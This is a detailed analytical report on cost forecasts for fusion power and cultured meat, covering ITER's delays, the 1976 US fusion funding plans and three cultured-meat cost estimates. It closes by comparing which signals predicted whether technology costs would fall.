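| PLT, United States | 1976 | 18 | 5 | 0.04 | 160 |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 17 | 150 | 0.05 | 6,000 |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 220 | 4 | 0.8 | 30,000 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 500 | 7 | 0.28 | 40,000 |
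| ITER, France (planned) | 2039 | 230 | 10 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1984 the record doubled about every 14 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip. From 1984 to 1995 it doubled about every four years, and no tokamak has beaten TFTR since. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1984 would have expected the record to reach ITER's level in 1991.

The triple product is also a flawed way to compare the highest-scoring machines, because a very hot plasma can score well without producing much energy relative to the heat it needs. TFTR holds the tokamak record because its plasma was so hot, but JET came closer to breaking even in 1997 with a lower triple product.

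### Why the rise stopped

Between T-3 and TFTR, temperature rose about 140-fold, confinement time about 90-fold and density only threefold. Temperature can't contribute much more, because deuterium and tritium fuse best for this purpose between roughly 100 and 350 million degrees, and TFTR was already well above that.

ITER's designers plan to run at less than half TFTR's temperature and get nearly all the improvement over TFTR from a confinement time thirteen times as long. They made the machine very large because heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma. Experimenters had also learned in the early 1980s that heat escapes faster as heating power increases, which made large machines more necessary.

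Wurzel and Hsu note that people commonly blame the slowdown on the price of the next machine, and they put ITER's cost above $25 billion. The effect of cost is hard to separate from that of physics, because the physics determined the machine's size, which determined much of its cost. The flat record since 1995 also reflects experimenters' goals. JET's last runs with tritium, in 2021 and 2023, set records for total fusion energy, but their purpose was to practise long pulses for ITER.

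### The American plan of 1976

While the curve was still steep, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five funding paths to a demonstration power plant. It called them Logics:

| Path | Pace of work | Demonstration plant running | Cost from 1978 on (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | Perhaps never | No total |
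| Logic II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II costs more than Logic IV because a slower programme pays its scientists for longer.

Congress funded magnetic fusion at roughly the Logic II level in the late 1970s and then fell behind it. In 1984 it provided about $470 million, or some $300 million in 1978 dollars. Logic II called for $413 million that year and Logic III for $648 million. By 1996 the budget was about $244 million, or a little over $100 million in 1978 dollars, roughly a fifth of the Logic II figure. The oil crisis had passed, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) attributed the change of priorities to the country's new energy and economic circumstances.

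Supporters of fusion have a good case that this shortfall explains part of the delay, though they often say it explains all of it. The planners had warned that research at a steady level might never lead to a power plant. The government's Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) judged the programme technically ready to build a tokamak that would produce significant fusion power within the decade, but Congress did not pay for one.

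But the plan doesn't support the stronger claim, because it listed physics and engineering results as variables separate from funding. On the same Logic III budget, it projected a demonstration plant in 1995 if results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. Congress's auditors were even more cautious, warning in GAO's *Fusion* in 1979 that it was too early to assume that researchers had found all the problems.

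The plan's cost estimates were also far too low. It budgeted $400 million, about $2 billion in today's money, for a tokamak that would either test ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the plasma hot by itself, or serve as a prototype power reactor. ITER, the most similar machine now being built, costs more than ten times as much, partly because it is larger and the work is split among many countries. Still, a government that had fully funded Logic III would probably have run short of money at the first big machine, with a larger reactor and the demonstration plant still to build. More money would have produced results sooner, but a working plant by 1998 at the planned cost seems implausible.

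### What counts as energy gain

Physicists measure success by Q, the ratio of energy out to energy in, and its value depends on which energy they count. Scientific gain, also called plasma gain or target gain, is the fusion energy divided by the energy that reaches the plasma or fuel target. Wall-plug gain is the fusion energy divided by the electricity taken from the grid. Engineering gain is the electricity the plant sells divided by the electricity it uses to run itself.

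In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, where lasers crush a tiny capsule of fuel, ran the first experiment to exceed a scientific gain of 1, reaching 1.5. NIF set the record on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. An earlier shot with the same target design had yielded 5 megajoules. The laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

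The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the record shot released only about 3% as much fusion energy as the lasers drew. The "net energy" reported in 2022 headlines counted only the laser light that hit the target as input.

A simplified formula links the scientific gain to the engineering gain:

engineering gain = a · b · (Q + 1) − 1

Here a is the share of the heating system's electricity that reaches the plasma or target, and b is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity. Suppose b is 40%, and a is 50% for a magnetic plant and 10% for a laser plant, far better than NIF's lasers manage. Ignoring pumps, cooling and everything else that uses power, the results are:

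| Scientific gain (Q) | Magnetic plant | Laser plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 20 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 19 | 3.0 |

A negative number means the plant has to buy electricity. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a scientific gain of at least about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers. A laser plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF's ignition shots are rare.

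NIF mainly does research for the American nuclear weapons stockpile. In February, its director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. In April, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the weapons, approved an upgrade of the lasers. Evangelista (2026) reports in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* that the upgrade would add 20% to the laser energy and might raise the yield to 30 megajoules or more, a gain of around 12.

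### ITER's schedule

ITER is an experimental tokamak that Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in the south of France. Its designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power at a plasma gain of at least 10, but it has no turbines to generate electricity.

When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to create a first plasma in 2016. The cost now exceeds $25 billion, according to The Daily Climate's *Delays and cost overruns challenge nuclear fusion project*, and the schedule has slipped repeatedly. ITER (2024) compares the latest two versions:

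| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma | 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research | none separate | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

People disagree about how late ITER is because they compare different milestones. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* counts from the first plasma planned for 2025 to the start of research planned for 2034. ITER prefers to compare the dates for deuterium-tritium fuel, which moved back four years. Only ITER's comparison uses the same event in both schedules. But the public had heard most about the first plasma date, and the project now plans to skip that brief, low-energy test and start with a more complete machine.

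Presenting the new schedule, ITER's Becoulet attributed the change to late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. A shortage of money isn't on the list, which is further evidence against blaming the budget for everything.

Assembly has gone better since. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

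### Private companies

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes to match ITER's physics in a much smaller machine by using stronger magnets. According to the projected values that Wurzel and Hsu list, its tokamak, SPARC, would hold a plasma four times as dense as ITER's at the same temperature for about a fifth of the time, so its triple product would be only slightly lower. The company raised $1 billion in July 2026, after raising $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

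CFS's dates have slipped too, though by less than ITER's. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to pass a gain of 1 in 2025. Wurzel and Hsu now give the date as 2027. In August 2026 the company was still arguing that SPARC would succeed, in a post by Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. It plans a commercial plant in Virginia for the early 2030s.

Helion, a Washington state company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) still gave that date in June. By September, Neuhauser (2026) was reporting in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had begun to hedge.

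Other companies have chosen designs that score lower on the triple product but might be cheaper to build. In 2022 Zap Energy, which squeezes a plasma with an electric current, reached about the same triple product as the tokamaks of 1974. The comparison is rough because Wurzel and Hsu had to assume Zap's confinement time. Progress as fast as that of the early tokamaks would be impressive, but tokamak progress slowed just short of the goal.

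### How fast fusion costs might fall

Investors and energy modellers have generally assumed that fusion plants will have a learning rate of 8% to 20%. Tang, Noll and colleagues at ETH Zurich argued in *Nature Energy* in 2026 that this is too optimistic. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* gives their range as 2% to 8%, close to published rates for fission. In *Nuclear energy*, the group concludes that the leading magnetic and laser designs are unlikely to become competitive and that governments shouldn't count on them.

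Starting from a single plant, halving the cost takes about nine plants at a learning rate of 20% and about 320 at 8%. At 2%, the number of plants would have to double 34 times, to 17 billion, so in practice the cost would never halve.

A forecast of how many plants will exist gives a more realistic test. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025) describes modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which fusion supplies 2 terawatt-hours in 2035 and 375 in 2050. The 2050 output would take about 120 plants of 400 megawatts, running 90% of the time. By then the cost of a plant would have fallen by 13% at the lowest learning rate in the Zurich range, 44% at the highest and nearly 80% at a learning rate of 20%.

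Fusion has no record of its own to check these rates against. The Zurich group says designs with different characteristics could do better, though a rate of 20% would match that of solar panels. Even with a high learning rate, later costs would depend on the cost of the first plant, which is still unknown.

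## Cultured meat price forecasts

Cultured meat is animal tissue grown from cells in a tank. As with fusion, forecasters had no sales records to start from, but they did have the famous cost of one hamburger. Mark Post, a physiologist at Maastricht University, presented the 140-gram hamburger in London on 5 August 2013. It had cost more than €250,000, or about $330,000, according to The Economist's *A quarter-million pounder and fries*. Two years later, people were quoting a price of $11 for a hamburger.

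### From $330,000 to $11

The first figure was the cost of a research project. Post's laboratory spent about three months growing 20,000 strips of beef muscle, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin paid for the work with what The Independent called sponsored research funding. Dividing that cost by the weight of one patty gives about $2.4 million per kilogram.

The $11 was a projection, although CB Insights, a firm that tracks venture capital, reported that the cost of a patty had dropped from $325,000 to $11 in two years. In *The Cost of a Lab-Grown Burger Has Dropped Dramatically*, Ronson traced the $11 to an interview in which Post told an Australian broadcaster that it might be possible to produce a kilogram for $80. That is a little over $11 for a five-ounce patty, or about US$8.50 if Post meant Australian dollars. Ronson called the comparison misleading because nobody had made any meat at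 that cost.

A cost curve through the two points falls by 99.4% a year. The cost of genome sequencing fell by 79% a year in its fastest years. Extending the curve by one more year puts the cost of a burger at six cents in 2016.

Post had also given a low number on the day of the tasting. According to Scientific American's *Test-Tube Burger*, the laboratory had calculated $70 a kilogram "with the current technology", or about $10 a patty. In July 2015 the projection was $65 a kilogram, according to *Scientist works on taste, texture and color of lab-produced hamburger* (2015). In 2019 Mosa Meat, the company that Post co-founded, expected a burger to cost €9. That is again about $70 a kilogram for a patty of the original size, so the forecast per kilogram barely changed in six years.

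Others still described this as a fall in price. Maastricht University's *What's been going on with the 'hamburger professor'* put the burger at 200,000 euros in 2013 and about nine euros in 2019, as though both were actual costs. The company was more careful, telling Firstpost that the lower figure was its projection for "once production is scaled up".

At the tasting, Post cautiously predicted that reaching supermarkets would take 10 to 20 years, so the forecast could still come true by 2033. By 2019 Mosa Meat planned to be in supermarkets within two to three years, according to CleanTechnica's *Mosa Meat* (2019). It missed that date. In December 2025 it raised €15 million to lower its costs, and its chief executive, Maarten Bosch, said it was making burgers "at a price point ready for restaurant menus", according to Biofuels Digest's *Burgernomics* (2025).

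### Predictions of when it would go on sale

Mosa Meat's record is typical. In 2021 the research organisation Rethink Priorities gathered 273 public predictions about cultured meat, most of them from companies and a few researchers. Of these, 84 had come due, and nine were right. When it scored the sale predictions again after the end of that year, 90 had come due and ten were right. All 80 wrong predictions gave dates that were too early.

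Even the ten forecasts that came true may overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Some were only claims that a product was "at least" two or three years away, which turned out to be literally true. Others came true because Eat Just, an American company, began selling chicken nuggets at a private club in Singapore in December 2020. It charged S$23 (about $17) for two nugget dishes and lost money on them.

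The collection is limited because the reviewer did not search systematically and people who think a technology is hopeless seldom publish a date for it. Companies also need optimism to attract investors and staff, and the pandemic may have delayed a few products due in 2020 or later. Even so, these were the forecasts that outsiders heard, and they were a poor guide.

The review counted 113 sale predictions still open in 2021. All but 18 were for dates no more than five years ahead, and most have since come due. A few companies did start selling in that time, mostly to restaurants and usually late. Memphis Meats, now called Upside Foods, said in 2018 that it hoped to be on high-end menus in 2019 and to match grocery prices, at $3 to $4 a pound, by 2021. Its chicken reached one restaurant in San Francisco in 2023. Two Israeli companies, Aleph Farms and SuperMeat, also missed their dates. Aleph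 Farms expected to have a steak ready to sell by the end of 2020, and SuperMeat expected to be on supermarket shelves by about 2021.

Predictions about price did worse than predictions about sales. The review found 28 predictions that cultured meat would cost no more than ordinary meat. The dates for three of them had passed by 2021, and all three were wrong. Most of the others were for years between 2024 and 2031, and those for years up to 2026 have also failed.

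### Three engineering cost estimates

Without sales data, analysts had to add up what a future factory would spend. *Nutrient recovery in cultured meat systems* found published costs ranging from $2 to $400,000 per kilogram. Three estimates have shaped most of the debate, and they differ mainly in a few assumptions.

Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard (2021), in *TEA of cultivated meat*, worked for the Dutch consultancy CE Delft. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, commissioned the study, and more than fifteen companies supplied data in confidence. The authors modelled a plant making 10,000 tonnes a year around 2030. With the ingredient prices of 2020, a kilogram would have cost between $150 and $22,421. They then started from the $150 and changed one assumption at a time:

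| Assumption added | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sparing use of ingredients, lowest 2020 prices | $150 |
| Growth factors 1,000 times cheaper | $116 |
| Other proteins 100 times cheaper, and a fifth as much of them | $17.72 |
| Investors accept a 30-year payback instead of 4 years | $8.04 |
| Production takes 25% less time | $7.16 |
| Larger cells | $6.43 |

Growth factors are proteins that signal cells to multiply. The "other proteins" are mainly albumin. Some companies reported needing large amounts of it, while others reported needing almost none.

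Humbird (2021), *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, based its estimates on the engineering of drug factories, which already grow animal cells in steel tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds the Good Food Institute, paid for the work. Humbird estimated that cells would cost $37 a kilogram to grow in batches and $51 by perfusion, a continuous process in which filters hold the cells back while fresh liquid flows through.

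*Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken* (Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a theoretical plant with 50,000 litres of tanks could produce chicken for $6.20 a pound, about the price of organic chicken. The estimate was based on an experiment that grew chicken cells continuously for over 20 days. Yaakov Nahmias, a co-author, had founded the cultured-meat company Believer Meats.

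The main assumptions, with each estimate's lowest main figure:

| | Vergeer and colleagues | Humbird, batch | Pasitka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilogram | $6.43 | $37 | $13.75 |
| Growth medium | Projected 2030 prices | Purified amino acids | $0.63 a litre |
| Cells per litre | about 250 g | 110 g | 430 g |
| Largest tank | 10,000 litres | 20,000 litres | 25,000 litres |
| Clean rooms | No | Yes | Not specified |
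| Yearly charge on investment | 3% | 15% | 15% |

The $13.75 a kilogram, the tank size and the capital charge for Pasitka and colleagues come from *TEA Comparison*, a largely AI-generated summary by The Unjournal, a group that organises reviews of research. The summary describes the $6 a pound as the cost of a half-plant blend, but $13.75 a kilogram is $6.24 a pound, so they appear to be the same figure in different units.

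### What the cells eat

The growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells, accounts for the largest part of the disagreement. In Humbird's batch plant, amino acids and sugar cost $19 per kilogram of meat, of which sugar is only $0.24, and growth factors cost $3. Amino acids are expensive because factories make many of them in small amounts. Humbird estimated their prices from the general relation between output and price, assuming an industry that makes 100,000 tonnes of meat a year.

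Soybean meal broken down by enzymes would be a cheaper source of amino acids. At $2 a kilogram, the resulting mixture would lower the total cost from $37 to about $22. Humbird warned that no such product could yet feed cells without supplements.

The Good Food Institute objected that Humbird's prices were for purer ingredients than necessary. Its *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* cites early data from Nutreco, an animal-feed company, in which food-grade amino acids worked as well as pharmaceutical-grade ones. Later work by the institute suggests that Humbird's amino acid prices were two to ten times too high, according to The Unjournal. If so, the total falls to between $20 and $28, close to the soybean figure.

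Vergeer and colleagues relied far more on prices that did not yet exist. Their biggest saving, $98 a kilogram, comes from the cheaper proteins and is based on claims from industry sources. *Entomoculture* points out that their data are proprietary, so others cannot reproduce the result.

### How many cells fit in a tank

Animal cells release ammonia and carbon dioxide, which slow their growth. Humbird calculated that this waste would limit an ordinary cell line to 7 grams of cells per litre. The $37 estimate therefore assumes an improved line that uses nutrients more efficiently and reaches 110 grams. In tanks above 20,000 litres, carbon dioxide becomes the limit. Operators can remove it by bubbling gas through faster, but the bubbles eventually kill the cells. Bigger tanks are cheaper per litre, but this limit removes much of that saving. Estimated costs were lowest at 50,000 litres.

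Crowding also limits how many cells a tank can hold. Once cells fill about a quarter of the liquid, they collide so often that the mixture thickens sharply. In their original best case, Vergeer and colleagues combined four times the usual number of cells with larger cells. Multiplying the two shows that the cells would have filled the entire tank. After publication, they withdrew the combination as physically impossible, but the trade press had already spread the result. Just Food had reported that cultured meat could cost $5.66 a kilogram by 2030. The corrected best case of $6.43 still has cells filling exactly a quarter of the tank.

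Pasitka and colleagues measured a cell density of 430 grams per litre, far above Humbird's ceiling of 258. This is the best evidence that Humbird was too cautious about what cells can do, but it doesn't show whether a factory could achieve the same. Humbird found that the largest available filters could serve tanks of only about 2,000 litres, and the $13.75 estimate depends on filters for 25,000-litre tanks. With 2,000-litre tanks, the same analysis gives $22.27.

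Crowding affects the price less than people arguing about it suggest. The plant that Pasitka and colleagues modelled would make 2.14 million kilograms a year, according to Green Queen's *Cultivated Chicken for $6 Per Pound*, or about 43 kilograms per litre of tank. Humbird's continuous plant makes 35 kilograms per litre but has the highest cost of all, while the CE Delft plant has the lowest cost and makes only about 4 kilograms per litre before its last two improvements.

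### Sterility and the cost of money

Bacteria grow much faster than animal cells, so contamination can ruin a whole batch. Humbird assumed clean rooms like those of a drug factory, which account for $44 million of the batch plant's $178 million in direct costs. Vergeer and colleagues assumed the hygiene of a plant that makes food enzymes or amino acids, with steam-cleaned tanks and no clean rooms. They noted that lysine production is also sensitive to contamination and that factories do it safely this way. Clean rooms and other buildings add only about $3 a kilogram to Humbird's estimate, so dropping the clean rooms wouldn't close the gap. Neither estimate includes data on how often a food-grade plant would lose a batch of animal cells.

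The two plants cost about the same to build per kilogram of yearly output. The CE Delft plant, before its last two improvements, needs $450 million for 10,000 tonnes a year, or $45 per kilogram, and Humbird's batch plant needs $328 million for 6,800 tonnes, or $48. But Humbird spread the investment over ten years at 7.5% interest, which adds about $7 to the cost of each kilogram. Vergeer and colleagues spread it over 30 years without interest, which adds $1.50 before the improvements and $1.07 after them. They acknowledged that commercial investors ask for a far higher return, and suggested that subsidies or investors who care about animals might fund the plant.

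Those choices explain most of the difference between $37 and $6.43. Cheap soybean medium would remove about $15 of it, and the easier financing terms about $5.50. The remaining $10 comes mainly from growth factors, maintenance, insurance and clean rooms.

Putting all three on similar terms narrows the range a great deal:

| Estimate | As published | With cheap medium and a 15% capital charge |
|---|---|---|
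| Vergeer and colleagues | $6.43 | about $10 |
| Pasitka and colleagues | $13.75 | $13.75 |
| Humbird, batch | $37 | about $22 |

Vergeer and colleagues put the production cost of conventional meat at about $2 a kilogram, so even the lowest of these estimates is five times as high. All three estimates also cover only the cost of producing a mass of cells. Humbird estimates that turning the cells into food, packing it and selling it would roughly double the price, so $25 a kilogram at the factory would mean at least $50 in a supermarket for something like mince.

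### The case for patience

Defenders of cultured meat can fairly say that early cost estimates often look hopeless. Solar panels, for example, cost $115 a watt in 1975. Drug companies grow cells for the proteins they release and throw the cells away, so until recently nobody had much reason to make the cells cheaply. The growth factor FGF2 cost more than $1 million a gram in 2020, and its price has since fallen about a hundredfold.

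Funding was also small. Monash Lens' *Eight key questions about lab-grown meat* puts total investment at about $3 billion in more than 150 companies, less than an eighth of ITER's cost. It describes an American pilot plant that can make about 450 kilograms a week, roughly what one suburban butcher handles in a day. Humbird's ingredient prices assume an industry with more than 4,000 times that plant's capacity, so production has barely begun to move along any experience curve.

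The falling price of growth factors is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Humbird's estimate would drop by only $3 even if they were free. The lowest achievable cost may also be too high to compete with chicken. Humbird's method gives a cost of $3.87 a kilogram for baker's yeast, which grows far more easily than animal cells and which industry has been refining for decades. Cultured meat would have to cost less than that to match chicken.

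Expensive foods are a more plausible way into the market. Vow, an Australian company, makes pâté and foie gras from quail cells, at prices closer to $100 a kilogram. Conventional foie gras already costs at least that much, so a company can sell to its buyers without first matching the price of chicken. Those sales might pay for larger plants, but the market is far too small to show that cultured mince would also succeed.

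### The industry in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have approved cultured meat despite unfavorable cost estimates. Singapore approved the first product in 2020, followed by the United States in 2023 and Israel in 2024. In 2025 Australia and New Zealand approved Vow's quail, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared pork fat from Mission Barns, salmon from Wildtype and chicken from Believer Meats.

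Italy banned cultured meat in 2023, and Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, while Indiana and Texas each imposed a two-year ban. These laws shrink the market and may frighten investors, but they can't explain why 80 predictions had already missed their dates by January 2022.

Believer Meats, which had built a large factory in North Carolina, shut down in December 2025, months after American regulators cleared its chicken. The closure doesn't refute the $13.75 estimate, because the company never ran a plant at the scale the estimate describes. But it does mean that the company best placed to test the estimate will not test it.

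Shop prices are weak evidence of what cultured meat costs to produce, because the products contain so few cultured cells. In 2024 Eat Just's brand Good Meat began selling a mince in Singapore that was 3% chicken cells, at S$7.20 for 120 grams. That is about US$45 a kilogram for a product made mostly of plant protein, with less than 4 grams of chicken cells in each pack.

Companies also still announce projections as achievements. SuperMeat headed a press release "SuperMeat Achieves Breakthrough in Cost Parity for Cultivated Chicken Production". The projected cost was $11.80 a pound ($26 a kilogram) before depreciation. AgFunderNews reported that SuperMeat was running a 10-litre process and had calculated the cost of production in 25,000-litre tanks.

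For a May 2026 workshop, The Unjournal tentatively estimated that pure chicken cells will cost from $14 to more than $60 a kilogram in 2036. Its most optimistic band starts at the cost that Pasitka and colleagues calculated for a plant that has not been built. The CE Delft study's forecast is for a plant in 2030, so it isn't due yet, but companies have not kept their promises of supermarket sales and grocery prices by the early 2020s.

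## Which signals separated the forecasts that held from those that failed

A forecaster could have asked seven questions about each of the six cost curves before knowing how it would turn out:

- Does the record start from a product on sale or in routine use, or from a prototype?
- Does the unit stay the same throughout?
- How many years of data, or doublings of production, lie behind the curve?
- Is the product small and repeated, or large and built on site?
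- Is the cost still far above any credible floor?
- Did somebody measure the figures, or only promise them?
- Can whatever lowered the cost in the past go on lowering it?

The table gives the answers for one forecast per technology, based on what people could have known at the time. A "yes" always counts in favour of a further fall in cost.

| | Solar panels | Sequencing | Car batteries | Nuclear plants | Fusion | Cultured meat |
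|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | Nemet's dates for $0.30 a watt, 2005 | Past trend continued, 2007 | 8% fall a year, 2015 | US utilities' estimates, early 1970s | 1976 plan for a plant by about 2005 | Companies' sale dates, 2019 |
| On sale or in routine use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Same unit throughout | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Long record | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
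| Small and repeated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Far above any credible floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Measured figures | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Causes can continue | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Result** | Too slow | Too slow | Held, but slow | Stalled | Stalled | Stalled |

Each technology that became cheaper has at least four yes answers, and the three that stalled have none. But the answers indicate the direction of a forecast's error better than its size. Where most answers were favourable, costs were lower than forecast. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many of the figures energy modellers use for solar panels and batteries are still too high.

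The signals also depend on the forecast and when it was made, so the same technology can do well on them in one decade and badly in another. In 1975 solar panels were already sold to satellite operators, were small and made in repeated units, and cost far more than their materials. But the record was only beginning, and the product was changing from satellite panels to ground panels. The forecast of $0.50 a watt was a government target that depended on a budget, and it missed badly.

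### Where the figures came from

Whether a product is on sale is the easiest of the seven things to check. Nobody could buy Mark Post's hamburger in 2013. A cost curve that starts from such a prototype drops steeply as soon as anyone estimates the cost of a second copy.

Nuclear power shows that a sale isn't enough, since the loss-making fixed prices of the mid-1960s misled forecasters much as a promise would have.

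It is hard to tell a measured figure from a promised one because people repeat promises as results, as they did with Post's $11 burger. Illumina's promise of a $1,000 genome largely came true. Illumina was already selling the machines and had published a cost breakdown that outsiders could check for missing items. The $11 figure, by contrast, assumed production at a scale nobody had tried.

Forecasters often ask experts when there are no measured costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which experience-curve models forecast energy costs better than experts did. Experts did especially badly on new technologies, which also have too little data for a curve.

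Gambhir and colleagues suggest that expert forecasts failed partly because experts tend to revise their first estimate too little when new information arrives, and rely on whatever data are easiest to get. The survey questions may also have been too narrow. All 13 expert surveys in one collection asked how research funding would change future costs, but none discussed the effect of making and installing more of the product.

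### Changes of unit and short records

None of the six technologies kept exactly the same unit, so a forecaster has to ask how much it changed and in which direction. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) gives the Model T Ford as an example. Its cost followed Wright's law closely for as long as Ford made it. Later models performed better and cost more, so the trend ended when Ford stopped making the Model T.

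Their own subject, American coal power from 1882 to 2006, shows the same thing on a larger scale. The cost of building a coal plant fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. From 1970, new laws required plants to limit their pollution. An earlier study that they cite put the direct cost of sulphur scrubbers at about 15% of a plant's cost and cooling towers at 6%, far too little to explain the doubling. Pollution controls also made plants more complicated and slower to build. Plants became smaller too, which on a rough estimate would have raised the cost per kilowatt by 41%. Part of the rise remains unexplained. A forecaster in 1970 could have seen that the product was changing, but not how much the change would cost.

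Sequencing got cheaper in spite of a change of unit, even though the new machines needed far more raw sequence for each genome.

The unit a forecaster tracks may also become a smaller part of what the buyer pays. Lena Neij and Gregory Nemet find that hardware makes up a shrinking share of the cost of low-carbon technologies, according to a summary by IIIEE, an institute at Lund University. The rest is the cost of putting the hardware in place, which falls mainly through local experience. Atouife and Jenkins add that forecasts can differ substantially at the same learning rate, depending on how far the forecaster assumes experience carries over between regions, designs and parts of the cost.

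A forecaster can see immediately how long a cost record is, but even a long record does not protect a forecast from a change in conditions. Coal-fired electricity became 90% cheaper between 1902 and 1970, then 57% more expensive by 2006. DNA sequencing had only six years of data in 2007, and its cost then fell much faster than before. In both cases, even a precise average of past cost changes would have been a poor guide to later ones.

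### Why small, repeated products get cheaper

Size and repetition are the most useful signals to check early, because the difference between a solar panel and a nuclear plant is obvious without any cost data. Researchers have also tested these signals on far more than six technologies.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation. They treat a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of others, so that each change affects d parts in all. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version, which gives new costs to all d parts. The inventor keeps the change only if those parts now cost less in total. Over many attempts, the cost of the whole product follows Wright's law, with the exponent

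b = 1 / (γ · d)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If γ is 1, the learning rates are:

| Parts that each change affects (d) | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

Suppose every part costs a tenth of the most it could cost, and a new version of a part is equally likely to cost anything from zero to that maximum. A change that affects only one part lowers its cost one time in ten. A change that affects two parts lowers their total cost one time in fifty, and a change that affects four does so about one time in 940.

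The number of parts in a product doesn't affect how fast its cost falls in the long run. A product with thousands of parts can improve quickly if engineers can change each one without disturbing the others. When some parts are much more interdependent than others, they come to dominate the cost, which then stays flat for long periods between occasional drops.

This is a theory supported by simulations. McNerney and colleagues propose testing it on real designs, using charts in which engineers record which parts affect which, but had not yet done so. One obstacle is that γ is hard to measure independently. The model also counts attempts at improvement, which production only approximates, and assumes that inventors learn nothing from failed attempts.

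Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) compared published learning rates in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*. They covered 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), and sorted them by how complex the design is and how much builders have to adapt it to each site. Solar panels are simple and look the same in every country, while nuclear plants are complex and need adapting to each place and its regulations.

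In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt told Roberts that a product's complexity can be judged by whether changing one component means changing many others. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without trouble, but longer blades can eventually break a wind turbine. Schmidt added that a manufacturing process can also be too simple, which leaves little to improve. A stone axe takes about five steps to make, while a solar panel takes hundreds. In newer work, unpublished at the time, the group had found that high learning rates seem to need a fairly complex manufacturing process as well as a simple product.

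Technologies can move on these scales. Early wind turbines varied widely from place to place, but manufacturers later settled on common platforms with small local changes. Small modular reactors are an attempt at a similar move for nuclear power.

Malhotra and Schmidt call for more systematic and replicable ways to place technologies on the two scales. Sievert and colleagues tried one in 2024, and the geothermal study describes the results. Sievert's team asked experts to rate each component's complexity and need for customisation, which experts do reliably, and then assigned learning rates from the published record. This avoids asking experts for a price, which they are bad at. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. But three technologies make a small test, and wide ranges overlap easily. Solar panels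 also weren't an independent case, because they had been one of Malhotra and Schmidt's main examples.

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) plotted learning rates against unit size for energy technologies ranging from household devices to power stations. Smaller units had higher learning rates, and size accounted for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.33, p < 0.001).

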